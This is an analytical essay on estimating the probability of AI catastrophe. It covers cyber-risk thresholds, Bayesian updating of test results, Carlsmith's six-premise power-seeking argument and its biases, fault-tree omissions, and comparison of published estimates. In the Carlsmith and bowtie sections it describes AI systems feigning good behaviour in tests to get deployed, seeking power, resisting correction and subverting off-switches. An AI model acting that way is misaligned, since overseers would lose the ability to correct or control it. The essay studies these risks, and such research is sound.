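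For each systemic risk they identify, signatories commit to developing scenarios, gathering evidence, testing the model, modelling the risk and estimating it. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the risk again. They must complete the whole process at least once before they put a model on the market.

Each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and must justify them in its safety framework. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate, which it may express as a probability distribution. A company that adopted a numerical limit such as 1% would presumably also choose whether to compare it with a median, a mean or a high percentile, and with the first project's figures, that choice would determine whether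 the risk exceeded the limit.

Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. They see a similar gap in California's law SB 53 and in the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The code's preamble accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A calculation with bounds might qualify if its upper bound were close to zero, and the company would then not have to choose between averages.

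In January 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a method for setting limits on cyber risk from AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cyberattack thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. Most describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes automating an entire cyber operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Magic, a smaller developer, gives numbers, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new vulnerabilities, but they measure capability and cost, not the probability of harm. Google's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is an arithmetic mean, but Google gives no figure for it.

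Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. They propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks. A network can combine benchmark scores, red-teaming results (from testers who deliberately attack or misuse a system) and information about real attackers, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. A case study on phishing breaks the threat into measurable variables.

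The paper deliberately does not propose a single definitive threshold. Simulating a network can give the probability of an outcome and a range around it, but someone still has to set the risk limit, specify the harm and period it covers, and decide which figure from the simulation must stay below that limit.

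## Where the node probabilities come from

Any figure a regulator compares with a limit depends on the node probabilities used in the simulation. Analysts get these by counting how often something happens in tests or in the world, by asking people for their judgement and, more recently, by asking language models.

### Counting successes in a test

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose an analyst starts with a uniform distribution for the success rate, which is the same as Beta(1, 1). Adding the observed counts gives

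Beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7) = Beta(4, 8)

The mean is 4 / 12, or 0.33, and the 90% range runs from 0.14 to 0.56. The mean is a little above the observed 0.30 because the uniform distribution counts as two earlier attempts, one of which succeeded.

With so few attempts, the starting distribution matters. An analyst who expected success to be rare and started from Beta(1, 9) would end with a mean of 0.20. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the two analysts would nearly agree, with means of 0.30 and 0.28, and the first analyst's range would narrow to about 0.23 to 0.38.

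Counting works badly for rare events. If all ten attempts had failed, the first analyst's distribution for the success rate would be Beta(1, 11), which still leaves a 5% chance that the rate is above 24%. She would need 298 failures in a row to be 95% confident that it is below 1%.

Beta(4, 8) also describes only how often this AI succeeds on this simulated network. A model of real attacks needs a different probability, such as the probability that a criminal group using the AI breaks into a particular company. Ten attempts on one network are little evidence of how much success varies between networks. Staff at a real company may notice the intrusion and shut it down, which would lower the probability of success, but the criminals may help the AI when it gets stuck, which would raise it.

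The number of attempts matters too. If the group can try five times on the same simulated network, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (8 × 9 × 10 × 11 × 12) / (12 × 13 × 14 × 15 × 16) = 0.82

An analyst who entered 0.33 for a node that means "the group eventually gets in" would greatly underestimate the probability, even if the simulation were perfectly realistic.

Murray and colleagues therefore treat test results as indirect evidence and ask experts to translate them into probabilities. The researchers rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, an expert imagines an AI that can do that task but nothing harder, and estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The researchers then interpolate between the answers. If an expert said 10% for the third task and 25%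 for the fourth, the estimate for an AI halfway between them would be 17.5%.

In this scheme, an AI counts as able to do a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Mythos Preview would therefore count as unable to carry out the simulated network attack, although three successes in ten might be enough for an attacker.

The analysts first estimate each step without AI, from historical frequencies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the result. The experts start from these estimates. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about gross errors, but the test covered only one expert and three numbers, and it doesn't show that the other nine were right. A single risk model can take experts up to a month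 of part-time work.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Some nodes have no trials or incident reports to draw on. Nobody has observed humanity losing control of AI, so an estimate of its probability has to come mostly from argument. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and several of the models discussed earlier build on it.

It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They plan, using models of the world to pursue objectives. And they are strategically aware, so their models represent reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over humans. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

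| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
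| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The support for these numbers varies. Carlsmith bases the first on forecasts of AI progress that he doesn't discuss in the report, and invites readers to substitute their own. He bases the second on his expectation that many useful tasks need planning and strategic awareness. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead.

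The third premise gets only 40% partly because an AI only has to be safe in the situations it meets, not in every conceivable one. Developers could also train strongly against visible power-seeking, and tests might catch many problems before deployment. But an AI might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, and competition might push companies to deploy it despite the risk. For the fifth premise, Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less harm than the disempowerment of humanity.

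Carlsmith warns that the numbers are unstable and that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He notes that most of the friends and colleagues who discuss the subject with him were already worried about it.

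In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to over 10% without publishing new values for the six premises. Increases of no more than 12 percentage points per premise would be enough. If the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10.4%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah then raised this to about 4% after deciding that the probability for the fourth premise was too low, and called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both researchers worked from the same premises and arguments.

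### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, calls this way of estimating probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages that an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities into a small number that seems more rigorous than it is. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and discusses three ways the method can mislead.

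People may fail to update enough on the earlier stages. The product is correct only if each probability is conditional on everything before it, and that is hard to imagine. Take an invented case with four stages, in which governments and companies are either careless or careful, with equal probability. If they are careless, every stage has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, every stage has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each stage has a probability of 50%, so a person who multiplies those figures gets 6.25%. The correct probability is

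0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

The first stage has a probability of 50%. If it happens, people are probably careless, so the second stage has a probability of 82%. If each earlier stage has happened, the third has a probability of 89% and the fourth 90%. The person who answered 50% each time was right about each stage considered separately, but underestimated the probability that all four happen by a factor of five.

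Carlsmith conditions on the earlier premises, at least in part. The fourth premise gets 65% because, if the second and third are true, people are probably building tempting systems that would seek power. Conditioning can also lower a probability, and Carlsmith allows for this in the fifth premise, since a disaster that costs $1 trillion might make governments act. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether these adjustments are large enough.

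The number of stages can also affect the answer. If people are reluctant to go above 90% for any stage, the product can't exceed about 53% with six stages, 35% with ten, or 12% with twenty. Someone who wanted a low estimate could get one by adding stages.

Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

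The opposite bias can occur when a person lists alternatives. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They found that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone splits it into specific cases. For example, a person might put the chance of a serious accident at a plant at 10%, but then give 4% to a fire, 3% to a flood, 5% to an operator's error and 3% to anything else, for a total of 15%.

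Splitting can therefore push an estimate down at an AND gate and up at an OR gate. Both effects apply to Carlsmith's list, because the six premises are alternative places for the argument to fail. It might first fail at the first premise (35%), the second (13%), the third (31.2%), and so on, for a total of 94.9%. A person who reads the list as six ways to avoid catastrophe may find each one plausible and assign too much total probability to safety.

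*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, suggesting that people would give higher estimates if asked how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how to avoid catastrophe. It also mentions a similar concern from the AI researcher Nate Soares that it may be more natural to treat the risk as having many alternative routes than as a chain of requirements.

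In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that not splitting the claim has its own danger. A single claim can hide how many things have to be true, so someone estimating it all at once might overlook a necessary step. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better.

The report's appendix restates the argument with fewer premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%), and misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%. Carlsmith also rewrites both arguments as reasons why things will be fine, and gets about a 95% probability of safety from each.

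The check is weak because Carlsmith deliberately made the versions agree and admits to being used to the original six premises. Even so, they don't quite agree. The short version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the long version and possibly others. Its probability should be at least the long version's 5.1%, but it is 4.6%. The gap is trivial for an estimate of "about 5%", but it shows that even a careful person's probabilities can contradict each other slightly when they break the question up differently.

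Murray and colleagues face the same choice for cyberattacks. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts who estimate a broad step, such as whether a state's hackers get initial access, can draw on records of how often it succeeds by any route. If the analyst splits the step, she has to choose particular routes and will miss some. Different experts may also picture different mechanisms for each part, so their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when data exist for the whole step but not for its parts. That rule doesn't help with Carlsmith's premises, because no such data exist for the premises or their parts.

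### Models that take the user's own estimates

Because people disagree so much about these probabilities, some researchers have built tools that let users enter their own. One online model has a slider for each of Carlsmith's six premises. It also includes estimates from other researchers who reviewed his report at the request of Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15%, but their estimates varied widely, and a few gave no total because they didn't accept the division into six premises.

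The model can also replace each answer with a distribution as wide as the disagreement between reviewers. As in Froolow's simulation, more uncertainty lowers the median risk, here from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, but barely changes the mean. The model's builders point out that if catastrophe is the default unless six problems are all solved, more uncertainty raises the median risk, because it lowers the median probability of solving them all.

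Users can then give weight to arguments from outside the six premises, which compare AI risk with broader classes of prediction, such as past predictions of human extinction, forecasts by futurists, and claims that a new technology will transform society. A weight of 3 makes the six-premise argument count three times as much as these comparisons. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights. The choice of weight is as subjective as the slider settings and can affect the result more than any of the sliders.

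Workshop participants also interpreted the same premise differently. The $1 trillion of damage made little sense to those who imagined a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which need not cause any damage until the end. The third premise was also ambiguous, because even if aligned systems are much harder to build, some may exist and help with defence. To answer the fourth premise, a user therefore has to average over worlds with and without aligned AI, with fast and slow progress, and with strong and weak responses to early warnings. Two people who both answer 65% may have averaged over quite different sets of worlds.

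In 2026, participants in a research camp on AI safety published a tree with a different structure. It divides the future into scenarios that exclude each other, and users estimate how likely each scenario is and how likely a catastrophe is within it, over a period such as 30 years. There are four divisions:

- AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or it doesn't.
- If it does, the danger comes from several AI systems or from a single dominant one.
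- A single dominant AI has an internal model of the catastrophe it might cause, or it doesn't.
- If it has such a model, it expects its actions to cause the catastrophe, or it doesn't.

An invented set of answers shows the calculation:

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't raise the risk | 40% | 1% | 0.40% |
| Several AI systems | 30% | 5% | 1.50% |
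| One AI, no internal model | 6% | 2% | 0.12% |
| One AI that expects catastrophe | 12% | 40% | 4.80% |
| One AI that doesn't expect it | 12% | 5% | 0.60% |

The total is 7.4%. This structure avoids one problem with chains, because the scenario probabilities have to add up to 100%. Splitting a scenario in two leaves the total unchanged if the user gives both halves the same chance of catastrophe. But in every row the user still has to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, which the tree was meant to make easier. In this example, about two thirds of the total comes from the single estimate of 40%.

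Some readers of the tree doubted that the last two divisions matter, and thought it should include questions about how fast AI will improve and whether governments will act. One participant in the project later concluded that people disagreed about many nodes because they defined terms such as "goal" and "misalignment" differently. A probability for such a node mostly reflects how the user understood the words. The tool is more convincing as a way to find disagreements, because it can compare two people's answers and calculate how much the gap between their totals would shrink or grow if one of them adopted the other's answer at a given node.

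### Asking language models

Experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model instead. They gave it five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, one at a time. For each profile, the model analysed a benchmark task and then estimated how much an AI that could do the task would help an attacker. They averaged the five estimates.

The estimates were consistent in several tests. They rose with the difficulty of the task and changed in the expected direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defence stronger. When Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. But consistent estimates can still all be wrong, and these closely matched the trend and reasoning of only one of two groups of human experts. The five profiles also shared one underlying model, so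 averaging their estimates does not remove a mistake the model makes in every profile.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on a much broader question. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, using wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% interval, chose the most likely cause from four options and briefly explained its answer. Kauk queried every model five times at each level of reasoning it offered, without web access.

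| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' answers also agreed on the cause, with 88% naming loss of control over AI. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but at the highest level it raised the upper end of the models' intervals by 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to about 13% at the expensive end. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but the experiment can't show why. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates were closer together.

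The range from 3.5% to 15.8% measures only how much the models' answers differ, so it can't serve as a distribution for a node or as a check on an outcome probability. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent, because the models' training data probably overlap and probably include published surveys on this question. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The methods developers use to shape their models' behaviour may also have made the answers more similar.

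As with the estimates for the nine plants, averaging doesn't fully cancel correlated errors. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, the average of all 241 answers would be only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Even at 0.1, it would be less reliable than the average of ten. If the models all repeat the same published estimates, adding another hundred would make the average look more reliable without making it more accurate.

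Kauk considers another explanation for the agreement among newer models. Language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, so newer ones might be basing their estimates on information about their own abilities. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that the models agree because they share training data. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without published estimates still give about 10%, and whether models' answers vary with their measured capabilities.

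## Pathways, defences and feedback that the graph leaves out

An analyst can ask experts or language models only about the nodes she has drawn. Each round of a simulation puts new probabilities for those nodes into the same formula, which comes from the graph. An event without a node never receives a value, so it can't shift the mean or widen the range of results.

Suppose the plant with two valves stands near a geological fault, and there is a 1% chance that an earthquake cracks the vessel and causes the catastrophe whatever the valves do. The outcome probability is then

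1 − (1 − 0.0052) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0151

or about 1.5%. An analyst who never thought of earthquakes would still get a mean of 0.52%, however many rounds she ran.

Skilled people make this mistake even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list most failure modes in advance. They think this assumption suits engineered systems with well-understood parts much better than AI systems with open-ended uses.

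### How people estimate "all other problems"

Kaplan and Garrick handled missing scenarios with a category called "other", but somebody has to estimate its likelihood. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this, using a tree of reasons why a car won't start. They describe the design in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

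One group of college students saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions for all groups included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Participants then divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

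Students with a pruned tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", giving that branch as much as the full-tree group gave to it and the missing branches together. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group with a pruned tree | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | "Other" if nothing were lost |
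|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing share into "other", and the second group about 28%. Both groups gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people with pruned trees also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. Splitting one branch into two made its causes seem more important.

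Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but by their own figures the mechanics did somewhat better. They moved about 41% of the missing share, against 16% for students with the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported a similar result. In that experiment, people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little, but were less biased than people who knew less.

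Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three explanations for this: people may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which causes belong under "other", or may trust whoever drew the tree. An analyst could counter forgetfulness by asking experts to list causes before showing them a graph, but that wouldn't help much with experts who assume she has already included everything important.

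There is little reason to expect estimates of the "other" nodes in Barrett and Baum's tree to be better than the mechanics' estimates, because mechanics have seen cars fail for reasons outside the diagram, while nobody has seen a superintelligence catastrophe of any kind.

### Whether an incomplete model gives a lower bound

If people leave out pathways and give too little probability to "other", a model's result should be too low. Carlsmith reasoned this way when he called the product of his six premises' probabilities a lower bound. The reasoning is valid if the listed pathways have the right probabilities, because adding ways for an event to happen can't make it less likely. But a pathway's probability is right only if it allows for every defence that might interrupt it.

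Suppose that when both valves fail, an operator shuts the plant down in time in three cases out of four. The probability of catastrophe through the valves then falls from 0.52% to 0.13%. An analyst who left out both the operator and the earthquake would report 0.52% when the correct figure is 1.13%. If the chance of a fatal earthquake were 0.1% instead of 1%, the correct figure would be 0.23%, and her estimate would be more than twice that. Because she doesn't know how large the omissions are, she can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

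An analyst of AI risk can look for forgotten defences by listing the ways humanity could survive and checking whether her graph has a node for each. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies such ways. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false. For example, scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful.

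Recovery is another defence that a graph can easily leave out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and argues that each needs its own explanation. A disaster that kills many people doesn't lead to extinction unless intervention, adaptation and recovery all fail. Ending a model at the disaster and labelling it "existential catastrophe" amounts to assuming that all three are certain to fail.

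Overcounting also raises the result. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), the preprint with the bowtie diagram, adds up the probabilities of six pathways, including power-seeking, deceptive alignment, loss of corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and subversion of the off-switch. One AI that hid its goals, gathered power and disabled its off-switch would fit several of these at once. The six probabilities sum to 12.4% at the most likely inputs. If all six pathways described the same episodes, the probability of losing control could be as low as that of the largest pathway, which might be little more than 2%. The true probability is presumably well above that, but it could still be below the sum.

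### Writing scenarios and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose searching for missing scenarios routinely. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on experience covers only the first group. To keep moving events out of the third, one team would write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the estimates, and the two teams would start again.

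The model for this is a 2024 exercise in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had gone off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate property damage, losses from interrupted business and claims from injured workers.

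Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that the writers and the underwriters should work independently and study several kinds of risk in parallel, and that scenarios should describe in detail the causes and what might limit the harm. They expect this to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency, because an underwriter can give an implausible story a low probability. They accept that some catastrophes will remain unimagined.

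The Atlanta exercise supports only part of the proposal. Insurers have to estimate the losses, which they can work out from maps and policies, but not the probability of the bomb. Detail also makes that probability harder to estimate. A bomb at that corner at that hour has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriter has to decide how wide a range of similar attacks the scenario represents. Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Separating the teams doesn't protect an underwriter from this effect. Still, a scenario with a doubtful probability is at least in the graph, where a later analyst can correct the number.

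### Loops, races and timing

An event graph can't contain loops, so even a complete list of events may not fit into one. For example, dams and levees make floods rarer, so more people build on the flood plain, and according to Slovic and colleagues the average yearly loss can become larger than it was before the dams. A graph with arrows from the dams to the new houses and from the houses to the flood damage can't also have an arrow from the damage back to the decision to build more dams.

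Competition between companies has the same form. Imagine two AI companies that both start out careful. Each year, a careful company has a 10% chance of becoming careless if its rival was careful the year before, and a 50% chance if its rival was careless. Each company's conduct affects the other's, so a graph with one node per company would need arrows in both directions.

The usual solution is to give each company a separate node for every year and draw arrows only from one year to the next. The loop disappears because the influence always runs forward in time. Starting from two careful companies, the probabilities at the end of each year are:

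| Year | Both careful | One careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 3 | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| 5 | 35% | 18% | 47% |

If the companies ignored each other and each had a 10% chance per year of becoming careless, the probability that both were careless after five years would be 17%. The feedback nearly triples that probability. An analyst could add recovery by giving careless companies some chance of becoming careful again.

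Following six events yearly for 45 years enlarges the graph to 270 nodes. The analyst can reuse the same probabilities each year, but then she assumes that nothing else changes as AI improves. Otherwise she needs new estimates for every year, and experts already find it hard to make them for one.

Timing matters even without a loop. If dangerous AI arrives at a constant average rate of once in ten years, and a safeguard that would make it harmless arrives independently at twice that rate, the danger comes first one time in three. A graph that records only whether each has arrived within 45 years would show that the safeguard almost certainly has, and so might put the risk close to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as a difference between two quantities that change over time. They add that neither has an agreed measure, so for now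 the difference is a way of thinking rather than something to calculate.

An agent-based model replaces the graph with rules for how companies, governments or attackers behave. The analyst simulates them responding to one another step by step and counts how often a catastrophe follows. Such a model can include adaptation, races and recovery at once. But each run shows only whether a catastrophe happened, so estimating a risk as low as the plant's to within 10% again takes about 19,000 runs, and repeating this for 1,000 sets of parameters to get an output range takes 19 million. The rules are also harder to check than node probabilities. An expert may have a view on how likely a company is to skip a safety test, but few people can say what rule the company uses to decide.

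Other researchers give up probabilities to keep the feedback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers step-by-step probability models, fault trees, event trees and bowties, but chooses two methods from safety engineering instead. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who or what controls each part of a system and how feedback reaches those controllers. Touzet and colleagues describe its central task as finding control actions that could lead to a hazard. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for danger that builds up through normal variation in everyday work, without any single failure of control.

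A fault tree has no obvious place for that kind of drift, because its nodes are events that either happen or don't. These methods can therefore find pathways that belong in a risk model. They don't estimate how probable those pathways are, and a regulator with a limit of 1% still needs that estimate.

### Several graphs with weights

An analyst who can't choose between graphs can simulate all of them. She gives each graph a weight for how likely it is to be right, and in every round the computer first picks a graph at random according to the weights and then draws the node probabilities for it. The mean is

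P(X) = w₁ × P(X | graph 1) + w₂ × P(X | graph 2) + …

where the weights add up to 1. For the plant that might need one working valve or both, equal weights give a mean of 1.4%. The difference between the two graphs adds a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points, more than the 0.71 points that came from all six inputs of the original graph. Structural uncertainty can thus be larger than everything the earlier simulation measured.

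Evidence can change the weights. Suppose the initiating event occurs and one valve fails, but the other holds and no catastrophe follows. The plant evidently doesn't need both valves, so the weight of the graph in which it does drops to zero. For a catastrophe with no near misses on record, the weights stay as the analyst first set them. Each extra graph also needs its own estimates, and graphs by people who have read the same papers are likely to omit the same things.

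### The chance that the argument is wrong

Weights that add up to 1 leave nothing for the possibility that every graph is wrong. Ord and colleagues give it a term of its own. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk study provides P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound, while the decision depends on

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

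Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1%, there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059

The total is 0.59%, almost six times the model's estimate, and 85% of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Reducing the model's estimate to zero would only lower the total to 0.5%.

The correction raises the total here because the model's estimate was so low. If that estimate had been 10%, the same two extra numbers would have lowered the total to 9.5%. The formula therefore matters most for extremely low estimates of catastrophic risk. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it is, the total rises to about one in a million.

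For the probability of a flaw, they suggest looking at how often people make mistakes. One study of medical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An analyst can also separately estimate the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. If these are 99%, 93% and 98%, they multiply to about 90%, which leaves the 10% chance of error in the example.

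The word "adequate" is important because no graph of a whole society is strictly correct. The 10% should be the chance that the graph is wrong enough to affect the decision. For a model of AI catastrophe, which has no record of successful predictions, 10% looks too low.

The risk if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit, and the error rates don't measure it. In their main example, a safety study for a particle collider on Long Island put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The collider ran for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a serious flaw in the argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected the flaw, the limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion, so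 the danger was no greater even though the original argument was unsound.

An analyst can sometimes avoid estimating the risk if the model is wrong by working backwards from a limit on the total risk. If the limit is 1%, the model gives a risk of 0.1% and there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, the project passes unless the risk in that case exceeds 9.1%. People who can't agree on an estimate of 5% may still agree on whether the risk is above or below 9.1%. A second argument for the same conclusion also helps if it could fail only for unrelated reasons. Two such arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, are both wrong 1% of the time. With a 5% risk if both are wrong, the total falls from 0.59% to about 0.15%.

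### Four models of AI catastrophe compared

Published models of AI catastrophe offer less independent support than you would expect from their number, and they don't all estimate the same thing. They include Carlsmith's premises, Froolow's simulation, the bowtie and a Bayesian network written in response to the same contest as Froolow's essay. The network's creator, a specialist in modelling inference, objected that a simple chain of steps hides common causes. For instance, a strong incentive to have AGI makes people more likely both to build it and to deploy it.

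The same work includes a small example of how adding a missing node can change the result. If AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, the chance of AGI is 24%. Adding a node for incentives, with a 60% chance that they exist, a 90% chance of building AGI with them and a 5% chance without, lowers the result to 17%. The result changes because the new estimates imply a 56% chance of building AGI if it is feasible, which contradicts the original 80%. An analyst who had started with 56% would have got 17% without the extra node, so the node is useful because it exposes the contradiction.

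| Model | Final event | Condition | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | none | 2070 | 5.1% |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | AGI is built | none in its six steps | 1.6% (geometric mean of odds), 9.65% (arithmetic mean) |
| Bayesian network | existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI | AGI is built by 2070 | 2070 | 5.3%, plus or minus 3.4 points |
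| Bowtie preprint | loss of human control over advanced AI | none stated | 2070 | 12.8% |

The headline figures range from 1.6% to 12.8%, but much of this eightfold difference disappears once they refer to the same thing. Froolow's arithmetic mean, which is the average that gives the probability of the event, is 9.65%. Carlsmith's 5.1% allows for a 35% chance that the relevant AI won't be feasible by 2070. It rises to 7.9% if that AI is assumed to be feasible, and to 9.9% if strong incentives to build it are also assumed. Such assumptions make a large difference to the network's estimate too, which is only 1.7% when it doesn't assume that AGI is built.

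Losing control comes earlier than an existential catastrophe. It perhaps resembles Carlsmith's fourth premise, in which AI systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. He gave his first four premises a joint probability of 13.5%. Multiplying the bowtie's 12.8% by the probabilities of his last two premises, 40% and 95%, gives 4.9%, or between 7.5% and 9.4% if the AI exists. On that condition, the estimates from all four models lie between 5.3% and 9.9%, less than a factor of two apart.

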